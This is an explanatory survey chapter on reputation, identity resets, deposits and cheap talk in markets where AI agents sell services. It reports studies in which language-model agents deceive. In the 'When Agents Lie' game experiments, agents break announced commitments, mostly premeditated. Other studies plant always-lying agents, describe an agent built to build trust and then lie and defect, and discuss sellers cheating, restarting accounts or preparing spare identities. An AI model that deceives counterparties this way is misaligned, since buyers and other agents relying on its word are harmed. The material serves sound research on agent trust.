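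If players must keep their accounts, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players can cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else. This fails if new accounts are free, because a player who misbehaves can return next period as a newcomer and receive the cooperation that newcomers get. Everyone could instead stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter every calculating player, but a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation permanently.

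In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players sometimes cheat them. They accept this because they will be established players themselves next period. If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players must cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to make an identity reset unprofitable. Average payoffs then fall to about 95% of what full cooperation would give. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. An established account must be worth enough more than a new one to stop its owner from cheating and starting again, and transferring value from newcomers to established players creates that gap with the least loss in average payoffs.

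In a market for services, newcomers might pay their dues by charging low introductory prices. This wastes little as long as they can afford it, because the buyer gains what the seller gives up. An entry fee could serve the same purpose, but if sellers differ widely in wealth, a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor but honest seller.

### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

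Buyers entrust more money and larger jobs to sellers with good records, so the gain from cheating grows with a seller's reputation, rather than staying constant as assumed so far. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem.

A seller's reputation has a level, its average rating, and a maturity, the amount of recent evidence behind that rating. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business buyers entrust to the seller each period. In the paper's numerical work, this volume is the square root of level times maturity, so a seller gets little business if it has a perfect rating but almost no record, or a long record of bad ratings.

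Each period the seller either stays honest or cheats. An honest seller earns a fee on its volume and chooses how much effort to make. Effort costs money now and improves the rating later. A seller that cheats takes a share of the value it holds, pays a reset cost and starts again with almost no reputation. In the baseline, the fee is 6% of volume and a cheating seller can take 70% of the value it holds. The reset cost is 5% of the largest possible volume, and a new account attracts 1% of that volume.

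Each extra dollar of volume lets the seller take another 70 cents if it cheats today. The same dollar adds 6 cents to its fee in this and every later period in which it stays honest. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, those fees are worth 60 cents in total, less than 70 cents, so the temptation to cheat grows with reputation. At 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, so a better reputation makes the seller less tempted to cheat. In general, temptation grows with reputation when the share of volume a cheating seller can take exceeds the fee per dollar divided by (1 − δ).

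This rule is exact only in the limiting case where a single rating barely changes a reputation. The table applies the paper's formula for that case to the paper's baseline values, scaled so that the best possible reputation attracts $1,000 of business per period.

| Discount factor | Business per period | Value of cheating and restarting | Value of staying honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $200 | $95 | $120 |
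| 0.90 | $1,000 | $655 | $600 |
| 0.95 | $200 | $101 | $240 |
| 0.95 | $1,000 | $661 | $1,200 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating becomes the better choice once a seller handles more than about $446 a period. This happens in about 48% of all combinations of level and maturity, the ones with the best records. At 0.95, cheating isn't the better choice in any combination. The share of sellers who would cheat could differ from 48%, because that figure counts every combination equally and sellers may cluster in a few of them.

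Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. When each period's feedback had a weight of 0.001 in the reputation, the boundary between honesty and cheating almost matched the formula. As they raised the weight to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, the boundary moved away from the formula, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. A higher discount factor consistently made cheating optimal in fewer situations.

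They also compared two consequences of getting caught. A seller that had to restart under a new identity generally had less reason to cheat than one that kept its old account with a lower rating. If ratings change slowly, one theft barely lowers the rating of a seller with a long record, so a seller that keeps its account keeps most of its business, while one that restarts must slowly build a new reputation. This result can be reconciled with Friedman and Resnick's account, in which cheats take new identities to escape their bad records. A market can prevent cheats from keeping their business by closing their accounts, but only if somebody can prove the misconduct.

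Two simplifications make the model's sellers look more honest than real ones might be. In the limiting case, good work no longer raises a seller's rating, so an "honest" seller does best by making no effort, and honesty means only that the seller doesn't take the money. The model also assumes that a cheat can take only one period's business before having to restart. If buyers needed two periods to notice, a seller with $1,000 of business a period and a discount factor of 0.95 would get about $1,328 from cheating, more than the $1,200 from honesty. Such delays are likely when work is hard to check.

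Another simplification has the opposite effect. Buyers in the model give a seller more business as its reputation improves, even when that makes cheating worthwhile. Alert buyers could instead cap what they entrust to any one seller. At a discount factor of 0.9, a cap of $400 would leave no seller with a reason to cheat, but only if it applied to the combined total from all of a seller's buyers.

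### Deposits that a cheat forfeits

A deposit that sellers forfeit if they cheat, such as a warrant, gives them more to lose. Blockchain developers call this arrangement staking and slashing. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the deposit is a fixed percentage of the seller's volume, so it grows with the amount the seller could steal.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and deposited money that could otherwise earn 3% a period, a deposit of 30% of volume removed every situation in which cheating was optimal. The paper's limiting formula suggests that about 8% would be enough. A seller that cared only about the current period would need a deposit of about 61%. Reputation and deposits can thus partly replace each other, since a seller with a valuable future needs a much smaller deposit.

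These percentages assume that a cheating seller always loses its deposit. *AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors in markets for generative AI, gives a condition that includes the chance of detection. Honesty is more profitable if that chance, multiplied by everything a seller loses when caught, exceeds what cheating saves. In the contract market, cheating saves 5. If buyers detect one bad summary in twenty, a seller caught cheating must lose more than 100. It loses the fee of 10 and future profits worth 57, as calculated earlier, so the deposit must exceed 33, more than three times the fee. If the seller had no reputation to lose, the deposit would have to exceed 90.

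Friedman and Resnick point out another difficulty with forfeitable deposits: some authority must decide whether the seller misbehaved. An entry fee requires no such decision. Theft of funds may be easy to establish, but a bad contract summary can look like an honest mistake, and an honest seller's deposit then depends on someone else's opinion.

Deposits burden honest sellers even when every judgement is correct. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing economies of autonomous agents, an agent must lock up about $376,000 to take on a high-risk job worth $100,000. Locking up the money for a day costs only about $52 if it could earn 5% a year elsewhere, but the agent must first have the $376,000. The paper concludes that only participants with cheap capital could sensibly take such jobs.

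Gatta and colleagues also find that a deposit can cost an honest seller more over its lifetime than a cheat forfeits, because the honest seller must keep the money locked up every period while the cheat loses it once. This happens if the money could earn more than 1 − δ per period elsewhere (5% when the discount factor δ is 0.95). A larger deposit can then increase the temptation to cheat for a seller with a lot of business. In the limiting case, this never makes cheating optimal where it wasn't before, as long as fees more than cover the cost of the locked-up money. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when fees don't.

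A deposit can also lower quality. It makes each unit of business less profitable, so the seller has less reason to work hard for better ratings. For sellers that never cheat, the paper proves that a larger deposit can only lower effort or leave it unchanged. The deposit should therefore be no larger than is needed to deter cheating. Effort also tends to rise as a seller's record gets longer, but to fall as its rating rises, because further improvement brings in less extra business. Buyers who rely on ratings alone may therefore find that top-rated sellers are making less effort.

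### How well the theory fits software agents

The theory's account of easy restarts fits software agents better than people, because a provider can copy the same model, prompts and tools to a new account and lose only the record. The record may also be cheap to fake. The ERC-8004 registries hold agents' identities and reviews on public blockchains. *AgentValve* (2026) found that posting a review to them on Ethereum cost a median of 5.5 cents, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found widespread manipulation of the registries through fake reviewers.

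An owner can also prepare its next identity before it cheats. Suppose trust takes 50 periods to build and the owner has enough customers for only one account. If it opens a spare account 45 periods before the theft and keeps it in good standing, it has to wait only 5 more periods after the theft before the spare is trusted. Its loss falls from about 175 to 43, plus the expense of running the spare, so a cheat worth 100 can be profitable again. Gatta and colleagues don't model such parallel accounts, but they name them as a natural extension.

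If buyers know that several agents belong to one owner, the same arrangement can encourage honesty. An owner might have ten known agents, each earning 10 a period and needing 5 periods to rebuild trust. If one agent cheats and buyers abandon all ten, the owner gains 100 but loses about 430. If all ten cheat at once, however, the owner gains 1,000 for the same loss. Linking accounts therefore protects buyers better against an isolated theft than against a planned exit by all the agents.

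Friedman and Resnick suggested a way to tie an account to its owner without revealing who the owner is. A trusted intermediary issues each participant one permanent pseudonym per market, using a cryptographic method that hides from it which pseudonym belongs to whom. Buyers then distrust anyone who uses an ordinary, replaceable account. For agents, the intermediary would have to issue pseudonyms to owners rather than to the agents themselves, since software can be copied without limit. It would also need to tell whether two companies have the same owner, which is harder than checking a person's identity.

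The assumption that a seller maximises its long-run profit is more doubtful. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on a range of games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. The prompt stated the number of rounds, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about 57% of the time in the final round, when the other player could no longer punish cheating. People typically cooperate in the final round between 10% and 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, much as a player would if it valued its reputation only for future gains. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in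 every round.

Newer models have since replaced these, and Affonso found large changes between generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. If such differences carry over to paid work, a provider that updates its agent's model may change the agent's honesty while keeping the reputation the old model earned.

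Smaller models don't seem to reason backwards from the last round of a game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that none of the models tested did so, although one with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end. Some models do take the first step, which is to defect in the last round. In a transcript from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a Mixtral agent facing a partner that had always cooperated chose to defect in the third and last round because there were no future rounds to consider.

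But an owner doesn't have to rely on the model's tendencies. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes an agent for language-based economic games whose strategy comes from equilibrium calculations. When it plays a seller that can't make binding commitments, it recommends products honestly at first to build trust. Later it lies as often as it can while still giving the buyer reason to believe it, and it defects once too few rounds remain for the buyer to punish it.

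## What happened in online hiring when application text became free

Freelancer.com is a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. Language models made it possible to write a persuasive application there with almost no effort, and economists have used the site's records to study the effects. Their work provides field evidence on how a signal loses its value when it takes much less effort to produce, but it covers people using language models, not agents trading with one another. It is also more relevant to lost information than to lying, because an application that a model tailors to a job need not contain anything false.

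### What a good proposal was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on an online hiring site between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. Each job paid a fixed price, usually between $30 and $250. Workers applied with a price and a short written proposal, and employers could also see their ratings and country. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile, and employers can't see which applicants used it.

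To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, covered whether the proposal engaged with this particular job, for example whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities such as relevant skills and clear English. A proposal that was almost a copy of another by the same worker got zero on the first five. The total ran from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application.

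Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 lower bid, when the average winning bid was $113. Employers cared mostly about how well the proposal was tailored to the job. In separate estimates, a one-standard-deviation improvement on the job-specific questions was worth $27, compared with $7 on the general ones.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
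|---|---|---|
| Price cut equivalent to a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut equivalent to a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time from first click to application | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

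Even a minute and a half of work on a proposal could help predict how well a programmer would do the job. Workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more tailored ones and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Time spent accounted for about 40% of the link between tailoring and five-star work. These results fit Spence's theory of costly signals, although the records don't show directly that better workers found the writing easier.

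After ChatGPT's release, effort still predicted good work, but a proposal's text was no longer a reliable sign of effort. Among proposals written with the site's own tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 points, and scores in that range had once given applicants a large advantage. The post-release estimate of the link between tailoring scores and five-star work rests on only 1,659 hires, but its margin of error rules out a link as strong as the earlier one.

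The timing also points to language models. A proposal that scored three points higher used to raise the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. This advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% once the site added its tool. But applications per job also doubled over the period, from 29 to 63, and ChatGPT may have changed which coding jobs people outsource. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes.

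### A simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed only the proposals. In the model, a worker has an ability, a, and a cost, c, which is the least they would accept for the job. The worker chooses a bid, b, and an effort, e, to maximise

P(b, e) × (b − c) − C(e; a),

where P is the chance of getting the job and C is the cost of effort, which is lower for abler workers. Effort and some luck produce the proposal. The employer judges ability from the proposal and the worker's visible characteristics, weighs it against the bid, and hires the best candidate or nobody.

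Nobody can observe a worker's ability (a) or cost (c), but workers' choices reveal both if each worker chose well. Suppose someone bids $140 with a 2% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.04 percentage points. Asking for $1 more would add 2 cents to expected income but lose 0.04% of the profit on the job. These amounts are equal when the profit is $50, so the worker's cost must be $90. Effort reveals ability in a similar way, because someone who puts in more effort than the likely reward would justify for others must find it easier.

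By these estimates, employers would pay $52 more for a worker one standard deviation higher in ability. Proposals correlated with ability at 0.55. More able workers also tended to have slightly higher costs, which matters once proposals disappear and employers give more weight to price.

In the simulated market without proposals, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers who are both very able and very expensive lose most, with 24% fewer hires. The average winning bid drops by 5%. Employers get worse work but pay less for it, and end up less than 1% better off. Workers' surplus falls by 4% and total surplus by 1%.

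All of these figures come from the simulation. The simulated market becomes worse at sorting workers, but the share of jobs that end in a hire falls only slightly, from 40.9% to 40.2%. Trade also held up on the actual site, where the hiring rate was 3% lower after ChatGPT than before and the completion rate was 1% lower.

The model fixes who applies for each job, so it leaves out the exit of good sellers that destroyed trade in Akerlof's car market. Workers also cannot choose to do worse work. The 1% loss therefore estimates the effect of losing information when everybody stays. But the simulation overstates how much information is lost, because it makes proposals worthless, while real ones in 2024 still had more than half their former value. It also estimates ability from effort rather than graded work, although workers with higher estimated ability did earn more five-star ratings.

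### Employers discounted everyone's letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the same tool more closely, using 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many important words a cover letter shared with the job description. Because only some memberships included the tool, they could compare workers who gained access with workers who didn't. Using it raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most from access, which narrowed the gap between them and better writers.

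Before the tool launched, workers with more tailored letters were more likely to get a callback, in which the employer opens a private conversation. After the launch, this link weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers vanished. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers in the second group may have used ChatGPT instead, but the result suggests that tailoring helped people who still wrote their own letters less because others no longer had to write theirs.

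Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by 51%, and those who hadn't by 28.5%. Cui and colleagues think experienced employers may have noticed the change more readily because they knew what applications used to look like. Most had little chance to learn from repeated bad hires, since employers on the site mainly hire for single projects.

It is unclear whether the tool helped the workers who had it. Access appeared to raise their chance of a callback by about 5%, but this estimate was not robust to a check for differences that might have existed without the tool. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to interviews, hires or completed work, or in bids and wages.

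The two studies agree, but they are not independent because they cover the same site and some of the same months. Cui and colleagues' starting point also falls after ChatGPT's release, when tailoring may already have lost some value, so the 52% could understate the full decline.

### Experiments with job applicants and recruiters

Results from two field experiments in graduate recruitment are more mixed. In *Labor market signals*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters to one of four large companies. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know about the experiment, rated that group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The weakest letters improved most.

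The better letters did not bring noticeably more interview invitations. Recruiters cared most about an applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing. ChatGPT significantly improved neither, although students repeatedly asked it for help with the section on motivation. It cut the rate of language errors by 39% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so these limits may have been temporary.

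In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each judged five of these letters. They were right about which ones an applicant had written with ChatGPT 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Recruiters who were told which letters involved ChatGPT rated the strongest human-written letters higher and were more willing to interview the applicants who wrote them. That finding rests on two letters, but it suggests that proof of effort still had value when recruiters could get it. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also simulated a market in which the best firms hire the best applicants, and estimated that language models reduce its output by up to 0.8%.

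Cowgill and colleagues measured directly how often evaluators misjudge people. They had job candidates and entrepreneurs of known expertise write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. But evaluators judged people from non-English-speaking countries more accurately, because ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts'. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an earlier field experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which a writing aid that does not generate text raised jobseekers' hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Help with writing can thus give evaluators more information when poor language had been hiding real skill.

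### What employers used instead

Employers turned first to work history. Galdin and Silbert found that on Freelancer.com, a reputation one standard deviation better was worth $28 before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024. Cui and colleagues found that reputation counted for 22% more in callbacks but no more in final offers. The results may differ because Cui and colleagues studied how employers responded to changes in each worker's reputation during 2023, while Galdin and Silbert compared different workers in 2024.

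Ratings kept hiring going, but they did not replace the information that proposals used to provide. A good reputation still predicted five-star work after ChatGPT. However, Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in the ability that proposals had signalled. An employer choosing between two workers with equally good ratings used to learn something from their proposals, and relying more on ratings cannot recover that information.

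It also makes life harder for newcomers, who have no ratings. An able newcomer could once stand out by writing a careful proposal, but now needs another way to get a first job. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

The remaining options cost employers more. When applicants had ChatGPT, evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments wanted 6% to 9% more of the expensive kinds of evidence, such as background checks. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests, or paying someone to do the first tenth of a job before hiring them for the rest. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes a cheaper method from a study by Jabarian and Reshidi, who let applicants choose between an AI and a human evaluator. Stronger and weaker applicants chose differently,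 so the choice helped distinguish them.

### What carries over to agents

Markets for agents' work have much in common with freelancing sites. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists repeated job postings, price competition, hidden quality and reputation as shared features, and notes that several websites for hiring agents opened in early 2026. But a freelancer's proposal used to be informative because the person who wrote it would also do the job. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models the opposite case, in which skill at looking good is unrelated to an applicant's value. This is closer to agent markets, where a provider can have an excellent model write the card for a poor one. These markets therefore start with uninformative text, roughly the condition in which Freelancer.com's simulated market ended, and without years of accumulated reviews.

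Unlike human employers, buyer agents may also fail to discount polished text. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it gave higher marks to those it had helped write, without being told which they were. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports the same bias in several models' ratings of résumés, and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) finds favouritism unrelated to candidates' quality. A seller could exploit this by writing its description with the model its buyers use. Buyers would then keep giving weight to messages that carry no information.

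Among agents, the number of offers could grow much further than it did among people. Applications per job doubled on Freelancer.com even though the site limits free members to six bids a month and members on the plan that includes the writing tool to 100. Employers read more applications per job, about 17 instead of 12, but a smaller share of the total. A buyer agent could at least read every offer.

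Agents have the clearest advantage over human candidates in testing. Trying out a human on the first tenth of a typical $110 job costs an employer about $11 and takes perhaps a day, while a seller agent can often complete a sample task in minutes. For work that buyers can grade, test results could replace much of the information they used to get from proposals, at least until the provider changes the model.

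Reputation did the most to keep Freelancer.com working, but it is likely to be weaker among agents because their providers can swap models or accounts. The site also holds payments in stages and offers to settle disputes, so an employer who chooses badly may not lose the whole fee. An open directory of agent cards provides neither protection. The small losses in the hiring simulations are therefore a poor guide to losses in agent markets.

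## Experiments in which agents announce an action and then choose

Records from a hiring site show which letters employers believed, but not which writers meant to mislead. In a laboratory game, researchers can compare what an agent said it would do with what it then did. The experiments in this section mostly test misstatements of intent rather than of quality. The players usually know all the payoffs but can't see what the others will do next.

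### Plan, announce, act

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. Five agents played the same game together for ten rounds. At the start of a round, each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their real actions in private. The announcements were not binding and had no direct effect on payoffs. Afterwards, the agents saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs. Each agent rated its trust in every other agent from 1 to 5. When planning the next round, it saw the ratings it had given.

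One of the six games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish gives $5 of enjoyment and costs $2, while an expensive one gives $10 and costs $8. Switching to the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, so a diner gains by switching, whatever the others order. But if everyone switches, each diner nets $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

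Shi and colleagues count a commitment as broken whenever an agent's action differs from its announcement, and call the break premeditated if the announcement already differed from the agent's private plan.

The experiment had 126 conditions, each with 20 groups of five agents. In 18 conditions, all the agents in a group ran on the same model: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. The other 108 conditions mixed two models. The table shows how often agents broke their commitments in the single-model groups.

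| Game | The difficulty | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A shared bill rewards expensive orders | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone loses unless somebody volunteers | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
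| Public Goods | A shared pool rewards those who don't contribute | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama varied most, from 10.1% in the fishing game to 98.6% in El Farol. Claude never broke a commitment in Weakest Link, where an agent that misleads the others about its effort usually hurts itself as well. The Claude agents all made the maximum effort and earned the best possible payoff in every round. This fits the theory that talk is credible when interests overlap, although GPT and Llama sometimes broke commitments in the same game and earned much less.

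Across the 18 single-model conditions, agents broke their commitments about 49% of the time, and roughly four-fifths of those breaks were premeditated. In the conditions where breaking was most common (GPT and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama in El Farol), more than 99% of breaks were premeditated. The main exception was GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, at only 4.5%. When it broke a commitment there, it had usually announced what it planned to do and then did something else after hearing the other agents.

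### Broken promises that helped or hurt the group

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT and Llama agents departed from their announcements almost equally often, but in opposite directions. GPT agents ordered the expensive dish every time, usually after announcing the cheap one, and earned $2.00 a round. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which earned them $2.99 a round, almost the full $3 available from cooperation. Llama agents were the most cooperative group in this game but received the lowest trust scores from one another, an average of 1.07 out of 5, because the scale measured whether an agent did what it had announced.

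The Llama agents' tendency to announce the selfish action and then not take it was less useful in El Farol. The agents nearly always said they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so they earned almost nothing, although two of the five could have gone and earned $10 each.

Promises also backfired in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma. A single volunteer would have protected the whole Llama group, but 98% of the agents broke their announcements. Everyone lost $5, which happens only if nobody volunteers, so nearly all of them must have promised to volunteer. Each may have relied on the others' promises.

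GPT gained nothing by lying to copies of itself in the Diner's Dilemma, because those copies ordered the expensive dish anyway. The experiment as a whole can't show how much an agent gains from a false announcement, because all 126 conditions included announcements.

### How honesty changed over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns over time:

- **Steady breaking.** GPT broke between 90% and 100% of its commitments in every round of the Diner's Dilemma. Llama did much the same in El Farol, and stayed between 83% and 91% in Public Goods.
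- **A quick turn to honesty.** Claude's rate in the Diner's Dilemma dropped from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, and then stayed between 12% and 28%. In Public Goods, GPT and Claude started at 97% and 100% and ended at 5% and 8%.
- **A gradual decline.** Llama fell from 72% to 10% in Weakest Link, and Claude from 95% to 41% in the Tragedy of the Commons.
- **An increase.** GPT's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose from 10% to 38% by the sixth round and then stayed above 30%.

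In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents suddenly became honest but did not start cooperating. They stopped promising to order the cheap dish, but nearly all of them must have kept ordering the expensive one, because their average payoff was almost exactly $2.00 in every round. Their trust in one another still rose from 1.00 to 2.92 over the ten rounds.

The two models that became honest in Public Goods differed in how much their agents contributed. In that game, each player has five tokens and earns 5 if nobody contributes, or 7.5 if everybody contributes everything. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 as its announcements became more truthful, so its agents were contributing more. GPT's average payoff was 5.12 in the first round and, after a brief rise, 5.03 in the last, so its agents became truthful about contributing almost nothing. A buyer who counts kept promises would rate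 both groups highly by the end, although only Claude's agents had learned to cooperate.

### Lasting winners and losers in mixed groups

When Shi and colleagues put a single Llama agent among four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma, it earned $0.82 a round and the GPT agents earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and the Claude agents earned $2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

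The paper explains the results by proposing that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Llama therefore cooperates when the others promise to, and they take advantage of this. Some of the results fit this explanation poorly. In the all-Llama groups, agents heard one another announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway.

The payoffs also show how often each model ordered the expensive dish, because everyone in a group pays the same share of the bill and earnings differ only by what each agent orders. With one Llama among four GPT agents, the GPT agents must have ordered the expensive dish practically every time. Llama must have ordered it about 69% of the time, so it was far from a consistent cooperator, and it lost money by ordering the cheap dish in the other rounds.

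With two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the result reversed. Llama earned $4.38 a round and GPT $1.53, which implies that the GPT agents now ordered the cheap dish about nine times in ten. This is not what we would expect if Llama were too trusting. By contrast, in a group of one GPT agent and four Claude agents, all five earned $2.00 a round. By the later rounds, the Claude agents gave the GPT agent a trust score of about 4, even though everyone was still ordering the expensive dish.

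Payoff gaps in Public Goods never exceeded 0.45. Shi and colleagues also describe the gaps in El Farol as small, but their full results include some of the largest in the experiment. One Claude agent among four Llama agents earned $7.40 a round while the Llama agents earned $0.04, because they stayed at home while Claude went to the bar. Claude's gain did not come at their expense, since staying at home pays nothing regardless of who goes to the bar. A payoff gap is therefore not always a sign of exploitation. These results also give a company little basis for predicting how an untested combination of models will behave.

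### One agent that always lies

In *When Agents Lie*, models chose whether to take the action they had announced. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) instead planted a liar in the group and observed how the other agents responded. In computer science, "Byzantine" describes a component that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously.

Four agents, each running on a different model, played five rounds of the Stag Hunt. If all four hunted the stag, each earned 10. Hunting a hare earned an agent 3 whatever the others did, and hunting the stag earned nothing if any other agent hunted a hare. Before each round, every agent broadcast one word. A planted agent always broadcast "stag" and always hunted a hare.

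Without a liar, all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. With one liar, that figure was necessarily zero, because success requires all four. The other three agents' choices are more informative. In the first round, 98% of them hunted the stag. After seeing the betrayal, 43% did so in the second round, and the rate then stayed between 27% and 43%. With two liars, the honest agents' rate fell from 100% to 23% in one round. The honest agents' average payoff dropped from 8.0 a round without a liar to 1.5 with one, half of what they could have earned by hunting hares.

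Agents that kept hunting the stag after a betrayal earned less than those that switched to hares. El Mir and colleagues call a model defection-prone if, in more than half of its trials, it switched to hares for good after the first betrayal, and cooperation-persistent otherwise. In the original group, the defection-prone models, Mixtral and DeepSeek, earned 2.42 a round, while the cooperation-persistent models, Qwen and Llama, earned 0.45.

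El Mir and colleagues call these types stable, and Qwen did keep cooperating in every set of trials, but GPT-4o was less consistent. It counted as defection-prone in groups of four, where it sometimes hunted hares before another agent had betrayed it. In groups of five or six, it switched permanently in only 10 of 27 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in all 17 trials in groups of four, but in only 8 of 14 in groups of six. Most of the models tested were also fairly old by 2026.

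The planted agent gained nothing from lying either. It earned 3 a round, while agents in groups without a liar averaged 8.0. A second version, which hunted hares only half the time, earned 2.64 a round, slightly more than its partners' 2.37 but less than it would have earned by always hunting hares. These experiments therefore show the damage that a saboteur or a faulty agent can do, but provide little evidence about when deception is profitable.

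Cooperation also collapsed in some groups without a liar. El Mir and colleagues arranged four agents in a ring and told them that they could see only their neighbours' messages. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds, compared with 70% when everyone could see every message. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, cooperation was perfect. They suggest that the agents became suspicious because they knew some messages were hidden. But the prompt that didn't mention the restriction also left out the number of players, and with that prompt cooperation was also perfect when all messages were visible, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

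### Messages that helped despite being unreliable

Announcements can also increase cooperation and payoffs. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play four two-player games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before every action. The researchers used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and presented each game in six settings, such as business or international relations. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs rose in all four games.

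These gains in stability don't show that agents believed one another. Without messages, Qwen changed its action at almost every opportunity, even in a game where one action was always better. Messages seem to have broken this mechanical habit of alternating. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's real message with unrelated text, Falcon was about as consistent as it was with the real message. Real messages helped Qwen more than unrelated text did, so their content probably mattered for that model. In 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made behaviour less stable. The study did not measure whether the messages were true.

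In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) checked agents' announcements against their actions. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours, and drew on a shared stock of natural resources. If the stock ran out, everyone lost. In some runs, each agent could tell its neighbours which agent, if any, it intended to attack in the next turn.

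These declarations cut the share of runs that ended in total collapse from 40% to 7%. But on average only 35% of agents survived, compared with 65% without declarations, and the number of attacks rose slightly.

When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of declarations did not match what the agent did next. This rose to 65% when the prompt explicitly allowed lying. Most of the false declarations were either threats that the agent didn't carry out or announcements of one target followed by an attack on another. False promises of peace do more damage than empty threats, but they were rare, making up between 0.4% and 2% of all declarations.

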